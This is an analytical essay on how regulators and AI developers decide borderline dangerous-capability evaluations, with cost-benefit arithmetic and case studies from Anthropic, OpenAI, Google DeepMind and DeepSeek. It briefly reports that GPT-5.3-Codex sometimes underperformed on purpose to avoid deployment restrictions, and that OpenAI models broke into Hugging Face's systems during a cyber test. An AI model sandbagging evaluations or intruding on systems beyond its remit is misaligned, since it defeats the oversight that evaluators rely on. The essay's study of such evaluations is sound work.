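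A regulator could limit the number of users of a product or tax the developer for the harm the product does to others. If everyone agreed about the risks, a tax on actual harm would give the developer the right incentives. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so the tax won't deter it enough. Limited liability weakens the tax further, since a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its resources. Charging for expected harm in advance works only if the regulator can adjust the tax for the developer's optimism. The developer would then have a reason to feign pessimism, because that would lower its tax. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

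The size of the beta test depends on what Guerreiro and colleagues call the information benefit-cost ratio:

expected future benefit per user / expected net harm now per additional test user

The ratio's numerator is the expected future benefit, counting only the cases in which the regulator would approve the model after the test. Its denominator is the expected net harm during the test. Each is weighted by the importance of its period. Suppose the test has a 30% chance of showing that the model is worth 5 units per user, and the regulator will otherwise withdraw it. The expected future benefit is then 1.5 units per user. If each user added to the test causes an expected net harm of 2 units and the two periods matter equally, the ratio is 0.75. A higher ratio justifies a larger test, up to the number of users that guarantees useful information.

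The benefit of learning from a release disappears if the release is irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so learning later that the model is dangerous doesn't help. In that case, Guerreiro and colleagues would allow only models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. Laboratory trials can still be useful before such a release, since nobody outside the trial has access to the model.

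Guerreiro and colleagues' policy gives the regulator a clear end point. After the beta test, the regulator must approve or withdraw the AI model, even though some uncertainty remains. Testing ends there because their economic model has only two periods, and they do not show that a third test would be wasteful. They also leave out the fixed cost of running a test, and they acknowledge that including it would leave some products neither tested nor released.

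Two other assumptions limit how much the policy can help with borderline results. Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs, so a policy can be optimal in their sense even if the regulator exaggerates the danger. They also assume that a beta test can reveal the harm. That is plausible for fraud or misinformation, which might appear among thousands of users within months. But a test with vetted biologists would reveal little about whether a malicious novice could start an epidemic.

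### When another test is worth its cost

The procedure in the previous section ended testing on a fixed date. The cost-benefit view offers a more general stopping rule based on the value of information. A regulator should ask for another test only if some possible result would change the decision and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the cost of the test plus the losses from the delay.

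At 13%, a regulator choosing between the safeguards and clearance should impose the safeguards. The regulator's expected loss from false alarms is then (1 − 0.13) × 3, or about 2.6 units, which is the most that even a perfect test could save.

A realistic test saves less. Suppose it flags 95% of models above the threshold and 20% of those below it, and costs 1 unit, including the delay.

| Result | Chance of the result | Chance that the model is above the threshold afterwards | Decision |
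|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 70% | 0.9% | Remove the safeguards |
| Flagged | 30% | 42% | Keep the safeguards |

Removing the safeguards from harmless models saves 0.87 × 0.80 × 3, or about 2.1 units. Mistakenly removing them from dangerous models loses 0.13 × 0.05 × 80, or about 0.5. The test is therefore worth about 1.6 units, and the regulator should run it.

The regulator should then stop testing. If the test flagged the model, a second test that didn't flag it would reduce the probability only to 4.2%, still above the 3.6% that justifies the safeguards. If the first test didn't flag the model, a second could reverse the decision, but it would be worth only about 0.1 units. Allowing for a possible third test doesn't make the second worth running in either case. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, so repeating the same test would probably be even less useful.

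A poor test can be worthless even if it is free. If it flagged only 70% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones, a model it didn't flag would still have a 7% chance of being above the threshold. The regulator would keep the safeguards whatever the result, so it would have no reason to ask for the test.

A larger test may not solve the problem. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much can be learned when a model gives no harmful answers to a set of test prompts. One example compares a model that would answer one prompt in 1,000 harmfully with a model that would do so half as often. If the tested model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the odds that it is the more dangerous one are multiplied by 0.77, which lowers a starting probability of 13% to about 10%. Lowering it from 13% to 3.6% would take roughly 2,800 prompts with no harmful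 answers, or 2.8 million if both models' rates were 1,000 times lower.

Kaur concludes that when harmful answers are rare enough, regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and ask for other kinds of evidence. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is dangerous if the rate of harmful answers is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones is more useful. If skilled testers could elicit harm from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt to elicit harm would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in Kaur's example.

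Once the safeguards are in place, a test can save at most the expected cost of a false alarm, however terrible an epidemic would be. For a $5 million filter and a 13% chance of danger, that is about $4.4 million. The trial of 16,400 people that a developer might need under the strong principle would cost $16.4 million even at $1,000 per participant. A regulator therefore couldn't justify demanding the trial by the size of the possible disaster, unless the result might lead to a stronger precaution, such as a block.

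If the model is instead unrestricted during testing, delay exposes the public to a possible danger, and the most a test can save is p × L, or about 10 units in the example. Kaivanto adds that an irreversible release takes away society's chance to decide later with better evidence, and he would include this loss in the cost of a false clearance. Including it strengthens the case for keeping safeguards in place until a useful test is complete.

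Sunstein points to US government guidance that recognised the costs of both delay and further data gathering. But he doubts that officials can usually calculate these costs, because the ignorance that makes them want more evidence also prevents them from knowing how much it would help. They can still reject the clearest cases of waste, such as a test that would lead to the same decision whatever its result.

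### Guesses, interests and victims

Critics object that the whole calculation depends on guesses about L and p. Under Knightian uncertainty, a precise answer may only hide the lack of evidence. Phillips-Robins replies with a version of Friedman's argument that even doing nothing is a choice, and that whatever officials choose implies a judgement of probability. Refusing to state that judgement doesn't make it more reliable, and stating it lets other people challenge it.

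This reply shows that officials have to make a judgement, but not that the judgement is any good. A better defence is that some decisions would be the same even if the estimates were badly wrong. At 13%, the safeguards are worthwhile if L is above about 20 units, so the estimate of 80 could be four times too high without changing the decision. At 7%, it could still be twice too high. The decision about the block is more sensitive to error, because the block fails at 13% with an L of 100 but would pass if L were 135. The objection is therefore stronger against expensive precautions than against cheap ones.

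Extreme losses are harder to deal with because the chance of a very large disaster may be much higher than a bell curve suggests. Phillips-Robins illustrates this with monthly changes in US share prices from 1871 to 2021. A bell curve predicts a worst monthly fall of about 15%, but the worst was 26.4%. If epidemics follow a similar pattern, a few extreme cases could account for most of L, and regulators would have little data about them.

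If L is large enough, the cost-benefit rule can also become as demanding as the worst-case principle. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. At that figure, a $5 million filter that could prevent extinction would be worthwhile even if the probability of extinction without it were only about one in 120 million. No practical trial could show that the danger was below that level, so the filter would stay indefinitely. The value-of-information rule would stop the regulator from ordering pointless trials, but it wouldn't remove the filter.

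Phillips-Robins recognises this danger and recommends that officials support any calculation based on tiny probabilities and enormous losses with a plausible qualitative case. He also argues that claims of enormous effects deserve more initial scepticism, which can reduce their expected value. These precautions are sensible, and they mean that his preferred method needs something like the credible-threat requirement in many precautionary principles.

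Another objection is that the people who supply the numbers have an interest in the answer. A developer knows most about what a filter will cost and profits if the regulator overestimates the cost. In the example, a developer could get the model cleared at 13% by claiming that the safeguards cost slightly more than 12 units instead of 3. A regulator worried about being blamed for an epidemic may instead exaggerate L. Kaivanto expects interest groups to dispute every number in his model. He argues that people who don't trust the science at all will treat the test as uninformative and choose according to their own view of the costs, so some will demand a ban and others will demand no restrictions.

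One remedy is to set C and L for a class of models before any developer has a result to defend, using estimates from people who don't work for the developers. The regulator could also publish the break-even point, so that outsiders can see how much an estimate would have to change to reverse the decision. Neither measure makes the estimates neutral. But precautionary principles also depend on contestable judgements, such as whether a threat is serious or a burden excessive, and exaggeration can be easier to spot in numerical estimates than in verbal judgements.

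Expected values also don't show who bears the harm. If a developer gains $100 million and strangers suffer an expected loss of $90 million, the total rises by $10 million, though the strangers never agreed to the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that a government can use transfers to distribute wealth however it wants. That assumption is reasonable for some financial losses. But nobody can compensate people who have died in an epidemic, and limited liability may leave the survivors with little compensation.

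Analysts can partly answer this by giving more weight to harm that falls on outsiders. If the weight doubles L for the block from 100 to 200 units, the block's break-even probability falls from 17% to 9%, so the block becomes better than clearance at a probability of 13%. The safeguards remain the better choice, because doubling their L also increases their expected benefit. Legal Planet raises a similar question about a regulation whose costs exceed its benefits but which helps the poor at the expense of the rich. Break-even analysis can show how much extra weight the benefits to the poor would need to justify the regulation.

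This reply won't satisfy people who think some risks require the consent of those exposed to them, because a large enough benefit can still outweigh a stranger's death even when that death is given more weight. A regulator who agrees with them could cap the risk to outsiders and compare costs and benefits only among the options that stay within the cap. Steel similarly applies his efficiency requirement only to precautions that have passed his consistency test.

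## How developers and public bodies have decided borderline results

When developers have published a borderline result, they have usually released the model with extra safeguards or reserved its most dangerous abilities for vetted users. Both precautions are much less burdensome than blocking the release, so on the cost-benefit view a fairly small chance of danger can justify them. The decisions differ in who had to prove what, and in whether anyone said when the precaution would end.

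### Claude Opus 4: a score inside the acceptable range

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as a pandemic virus and use them.

Anthropic described a trial in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten members. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without a model, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time) and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic divided the average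 for each model by the average without one to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. These figures compare the quality of written plans, whereas the uplift in the laboratory trial compared success rates.

Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's measured score was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it so close to the limit that the company was "unable to rule out ASL-3".

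A rough calculation supports that judgement. Anthropic reported scores of 63% ± 13% for Opus 4, 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4 and 25% ± 13% for the control group. The table uses the same lognormal approximation as for the laboratory trial, assumes nine people per group, and shows results for three possible meanings of "±".

| Meaning of "±" | 95% interval for Opus 4 | Chance that Opus 4 exceeds 2.8 | Chance that Sonnet 4 exceeds 2.8 |
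|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% | 0.5% |
| 95% margin of error for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% | 5% |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% | 20% |

Whichever meaning is right, the result for Opus 4 is borderline, and the probability that the model crossed the threshold is higher than the 13% estimated from the laboratory trial.

The other tests gave conflicting results. Deloitte's specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, well short of the 27 that Anthropic considered worrying. It scored 83% on one set of virology tasks and 72% on another. Anthropic treated a score above 80% as evidence of the dangerous ability, a score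 below 50% as ruling it out, and anything in between as requiring further evaluation.

Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on those tasks, so both results were in the middle zone too. Anthropic cleared it, noting that Deloitte had found it about as capable as its predecessor. An inconclusive score on one test didn't automatically count against a model. Anthropic weighed all the evidence together. This is reasonable, but it makes the next decision harder for outsiders to predict.

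The rule behind the decision is close to the strong principle. Anthropic said its policy required the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic therefore had the burden of proof, though the policy didn't define "sufficiently far". The company presented the safeguards as a voluntary step that the policy allowed, but they seem to have been compulsory under its own description of the policy. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that in unclear cases "we want to bias towards caution".

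The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of material about weapons. Anthropic also paid people to find ways around the classifiers and used more than 100 controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that copying files as large as the weights would take long enough for staff to notice. The company expected the classifiers to need only moderate extra computing power and to block some legitimate requests by mistake.

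In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg quoted Anthropic's description of the step as "precautionary and provisional" and asked whether tests like these measure an amateur's chance of making a weapon. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Opus 4, novices with language models were no more likely to complete the core sequence than those without. Anthropic had acknowledged in its system card that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real work. The step may therefore have been a false alarm, but the trial was too imprecise to establish that.

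Anthropic had said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In June 2026, it described the ASL-3 classifiers as a standard safeguard on all its recent frontier models, though it still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether its newest model had passed the same kind of threshold. A provisional precaution had become standard practice without a finding that the threshold had been crossed. Keeping the safeguards was probably right, because the models had become much more capable in the meantime.

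### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small steps

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition, but chose to treat it as High, calling this "a precautionary approach".

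Tests of ChatGPT agent gave mixed results. When OpenAI asked it to find errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored higher than its predecessors but lower than the median expert. On questions about practical know-how, it beat 80% of individual experts with PhDs, but not their consensus answers. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Seven outside specialists who tried the model found that its mistakes could still waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

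OpenAI based its decision partly on how these results had changed over time. Earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. The company reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold. This reasoning avoids the problem with small steps that Stefánsson described, because it compares each model with the threshold and not just with the previous model. But it doesn't show which improvement crosses the threshold, and OpenAI could have made the same argument about o3.

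OpenAI's decision resembles the weak principle combined with the proportionate one. OpenAI didn't treat the lack of definitive evidence as a reason to omit safeguards, and it had a positive reason to act. The precautions were moderate. The model would refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems would flag suspicious requests for expert review. One member of OpenAI's staff said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recommended the decision as an example for other developers.

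Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its precaution in place. When it released GPT-5, it explained the High rating in biology in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence, and in February 2026 it was still treating its newest models as High in biology. In its explanation for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI did not specify a test result that would lead it to remove the rating.

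### GPT-5.3-Codex and tests that can only clear a model

OpenAI used a more explicit rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI concluded from past incidents that severe attacks had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each one.

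OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. A model that fails any of them can be judged below High, but one that passes all three may still lack the dangerous ability, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For instance, their simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the High level and applied the safeguards, even though the security company Irregular had found that the model could not solve any of the challenges in a demanding test of multi-stage attacks. Once a model has passed the three tests, the burden is on the developer to prove that it is below the High level,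 and the model's failure on another test may not be enough.

The proportionate principle often lacks a knowledge condition that testers can check, and this procedure provides one. But the condition can depend on small differences. OpenAI had cleared GPT-5.2-Codex because it was not consistent enough. On the test meant to measure consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance. The simulated attacks are stronger evidence that the newer model was more capable.

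A rule that clears any model with one low score also depends on models doing their best. OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a refusal can't make a model look safe. That doesn't help if a model deliberately gives a wrong answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Even slight deliberate underperformance could be enough for the rule to clear a model that has crossed the threshold.

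OpenAI's precautions left the model widely available. Logged-in users could use its advanced cyber abilities by default, while OpenAI monitored their requests and sent some risky ones to a less capable model. People who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity through a programme for trusted users. OpenAI wanted to obstruct attackers without taking a useful tool from defenders, so it weighed the risks of restriction as well as the risks of release.

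Public discussion soon blurred the distinction between models that had crossed a threshold and models that were treated as if they had. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company said in its announcement that there was no definitive evidence of this. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post criticising changes to Anthropic's promises, was confused about how reaching ASL-3 differed from being treated as ASL-3. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the difference matters later, when someone has to decide whether to remove them.

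Google DeepMind sets an early-warning alert below each of its capability thresholds, so that it has time to respond before a model crosses one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert for cyber abilities, but Google judged that it had not reached the threshold. Later that year Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Google added safeguards as a precaution. An alert works like a safety margin, letting a developer respond first with closer testing and keep the full precautions for models that get nearer to the threshold.

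### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decisions about its model Astra are the clearest example of new evidence settling a borderline case. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

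OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. These precautions applied before release, which makes sense because such a model might cause damage during testing.

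Other OpenAI models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited both that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but might have seen those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component that had become public only that summer. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected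 browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

These tests were informative because they closely matched the definition of the threshold. Applying the definition still took some judgement, since it refers to "many" systems and OpenAI's examples involved only a few. But 25 days of well-chosen tests resolved more of the question than a year or more of inconclusive results has in biology, where nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment.

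In August OpenAI looked for the missing evidence and reviewed its provisional precautions soon afterwards, much as Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on sanitary measures requires governments to do. Unlike a government under that article, OpenAI was restricting itself and could have lifted the precautions at any time.

After the Critical finding, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It still planned to make the model available, with its advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Because some attempts might still succeed, a regulator following the worst-case principle would have withheld the model. OpenAI instead judged that its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

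### Mythos 5: a close call in the developer's favour

In June 2026 Anthropic decided a borderline case the other way. Its policy then had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model crosses this threshold if it can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

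Anthropic tested a model that it released as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards and for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, for selected users. It treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold because it could not rule this out with full confidence. It concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

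The evidence came largely from small groups of experts. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and someone skilled in using language models, worked on scenarios for a catastrophic attack. In a separate trial, seven chemists with access to the model did considerably better than three who had only the internet. The testers found the model excellent at mastering the literature and combining fields, but poor at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace most world-class experts, but thought it could probably speed up a well-funded team's work on a new biological weapon and "materially increase their chances of success".

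Those two conclusions are consistent because the threshold covers replacing experts, not helping them. Any capability threshold has this weakness, since a developer can correctly judge whether a model meets the definition even when the definition leaves out much of the danger.

Anthropic also seems to have required less of itself than it had for Opus 4. Under the rule it described in 2025, a model needed stricter safeguards unless it was sufficiently far below a threshold. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 was close to CB-2 and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. If the company had applied the 2025 rule to the new threshold, this uncertainty would have been a reason to apply stricter safeguards. Instead, Anthropic made its best estimate of whether the model had crossed the threshold, which is closer to a balance of probabilities test than to any precautionary principle.

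Anthropic still responded to the finding by giving Fable 5 new classifiers that detect requests for advanced biological research and, in Anthropic's own apps, pass them to an older model. Vetted researchers could apply to use the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic admitted that it had designed the classifiers to catch as much as possible so that it could launch sooner, and said it would make them more precise later. It accepted more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a dangerous request.

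So the precautions, except for security against theft, resemble the proportionate principle even though the finding about the threshold does not. Anthropic kept its existing security controls and acknowledged that a determined, well-funded state could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority. A finding against the developer might have mattered most here, because safeguards on the public version would not restrict a stolen copy.

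Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, and kept the same biological safeguards.

### Developers as judges in their own case

In all these decisions, the company that would profit from releasing the model also decided how to interpret the evidence. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders review the results. Outsiders such as Deloitte, SecureBio and Irregular ran or graded some of the tests, but none could overrule the developer.

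Even so, developers have repeatedly decided borderline results against their own interests, as Bengio and colleagues reported. This is evidence that "cannot rule out" has become a usable standard in practice. It is weaker evidence that companies would keep to the standard if it cost them a lot of revenue. With classifiers in place, Anthropic could still sell Opus 4 to everyone, and a company can use a High rating to advertise how capable its product is. There are few costlier decisions: OpenAI's delays to Astra, and Anthropic's choice to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The public record may also be unrepresentative, since a company that quietly clears a borderline model has little reason to publish the details.

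Companies can also rewrite their rules. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic has defended a similar shift on practical grounds. If the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, less depends on whether a model has crossed it, so the company may analyse that question in less detail. This is sensible for safeguards that impose little burden, and it fits the value-of-information rule. But an overall assessment gives outsiders fewer fixed points to check than a threshold does.

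The same revision weakened the most severe precaution, a pause in development. Semafor, a news outlet, reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Whether Anthropic pauses therefore depends partly on its competitors' progress, whereas under the if-then rule it depends only on whether its precautions are ready.

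A reasonable argument for the change is that one company's pause may do little for public safety if a less careful rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. But like the argument about users who switch to a rival's model, this one needs evidence about the rival, and a company that doesn't have to provide any can nearly always claim that it has to continue. If several leading developers reason this way, each will continue because of the others. A regulator could prevent this by applying the same rule to all of them.

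Some critics think the companies claim more knowledge in their frameworks than anyone has. The Opus 4 trial partly supports them. Anthropic set limits of 2.8 and 5, but with groups of eight to ten people, the trial could not distinguish an uplift of 2.5 from one of 3. Anthropic also said it was unsure how uplift in such a trial translates into uplift in the real world, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. Such precise limits may give the impression that the company measured the danger, when it mostly relied on judgment. Replacing the limits with an overall assessment would only hide this problem. It would be better for companies to publish the uncertainty with each score and state in advance how it will affect their decisions.

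### Written rules in Europe and California

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its chapter on safety commit to adopting a framework for managing systemic risks, meaning dangers on the scale of a whole society. The chapter's preamble recognises the important role of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment of a risk. This condition is close to the one in the European Commission's guidelines of 2000.

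The only conclusion the preamble draws from the precautionary principle is that developers should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. That would support OpenAI's reasoning about the cumulative effect of small steps, but it would not determine which way OpenAI should decide.

A later commitment has more practical force because it requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for the limits of their tests, such as failing to draw out a model's full abilities, and for improvements in the model after testing. If the risk is not acceptable, they must not simply proceed. A developer with a borderline result therefore can't rely on its best estimate alone. If Anthropic had applied a 15% margin to its limit of 2.8, the limit would have fallen to 2.38, and Opus 4's score of 2.53 would have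 exceeded it. The code therefore puts the burden of proof on developers, but they largely choose the standard because each signatory sets its own limits and margins.

California relies more on disclosure. After the governor vetoed the state's stricter safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. In their 2025 report on frontier AI policy, they argued that policymakers should consider evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. This is in substance the weak principle, since it rejects the demand to wait for proof.

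The law that California passed later that year requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and what safeguards they apply. The state doesn't set the thresholds or say whether an inconclusive test counts as crossing one. A company could lawfully promise to add safeguards only once a model was proven to have crossed a threshold, as long as it kept that promise. But a company that had published a stricter rule would break the law if it quietly ignored that rule after a bad result.

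### DeepSeek's margin of safety

The rule that most clearly puts the burden on the developer comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models so that anyone can download and modify them. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was still telling investors that openness was an unshakeable principle, even for the most powerful models. On 3 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, the company published its "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", which makes some future downloads conditional.

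The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek rates each model separately for each danger, by comparing it with models from other companies. Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the three levels:

| Level | Ability in the area of danger | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
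| L1 | Below the best open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models in at least one area | A documented margin of safety |

If DeepSeek can't show a margin of safety for an L3 model, it may postpone publication, publish a different version or limit some of the model's abilities. This applies the strong principle, but with precautions short of a ban. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that the company decides separately on downloads and access through its own website, so a model without a demonstrated margin of safety may still be available online. DeepSeek wrote that the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release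 a model, and rarely whether to release it.

The distinction between hosted and downloadable models is well founded because publishing weights is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, block users and correct its mistakes, but people who download a model can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek therefore plans to test models intended for download with its service-level protections switched off.

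The levels are less satisfactory because they measure a model against its competitors, not against a fixed amount of danger. This has some logic, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already free to download. But as the leading models improve, an ability that counts as L3 this year may count as L1 in two years, even though it is just as useful to an attacker. If every company allows itself to match the best open model, and occasionally approves one that is slightly better, the overall danger can rise without anyone having to show that it is acceptable.

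The policy also leaves the standard of proof largely to DeepSeek. The company sets red lines that its models must stay clear of. According to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, it bases them mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion of AI safety, and it documents the margin between its models and these lines internally. Outsiders may therefore never learn how large the margin was, or whether DeepSeek treated a borderline result as failing to show one.

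It is hard to predict from DeepSeek's record whether it will apply the policy strictly. A year earlier, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company for releasing a powerful open model, V3.2, without reporting any safety tests beforehand. The new policy differs considerably from that approach, but it didn't close any particular model when it was published. The first real test will be an L3 model that rivals are about to match and whose safety margin DeepSeek can't document.
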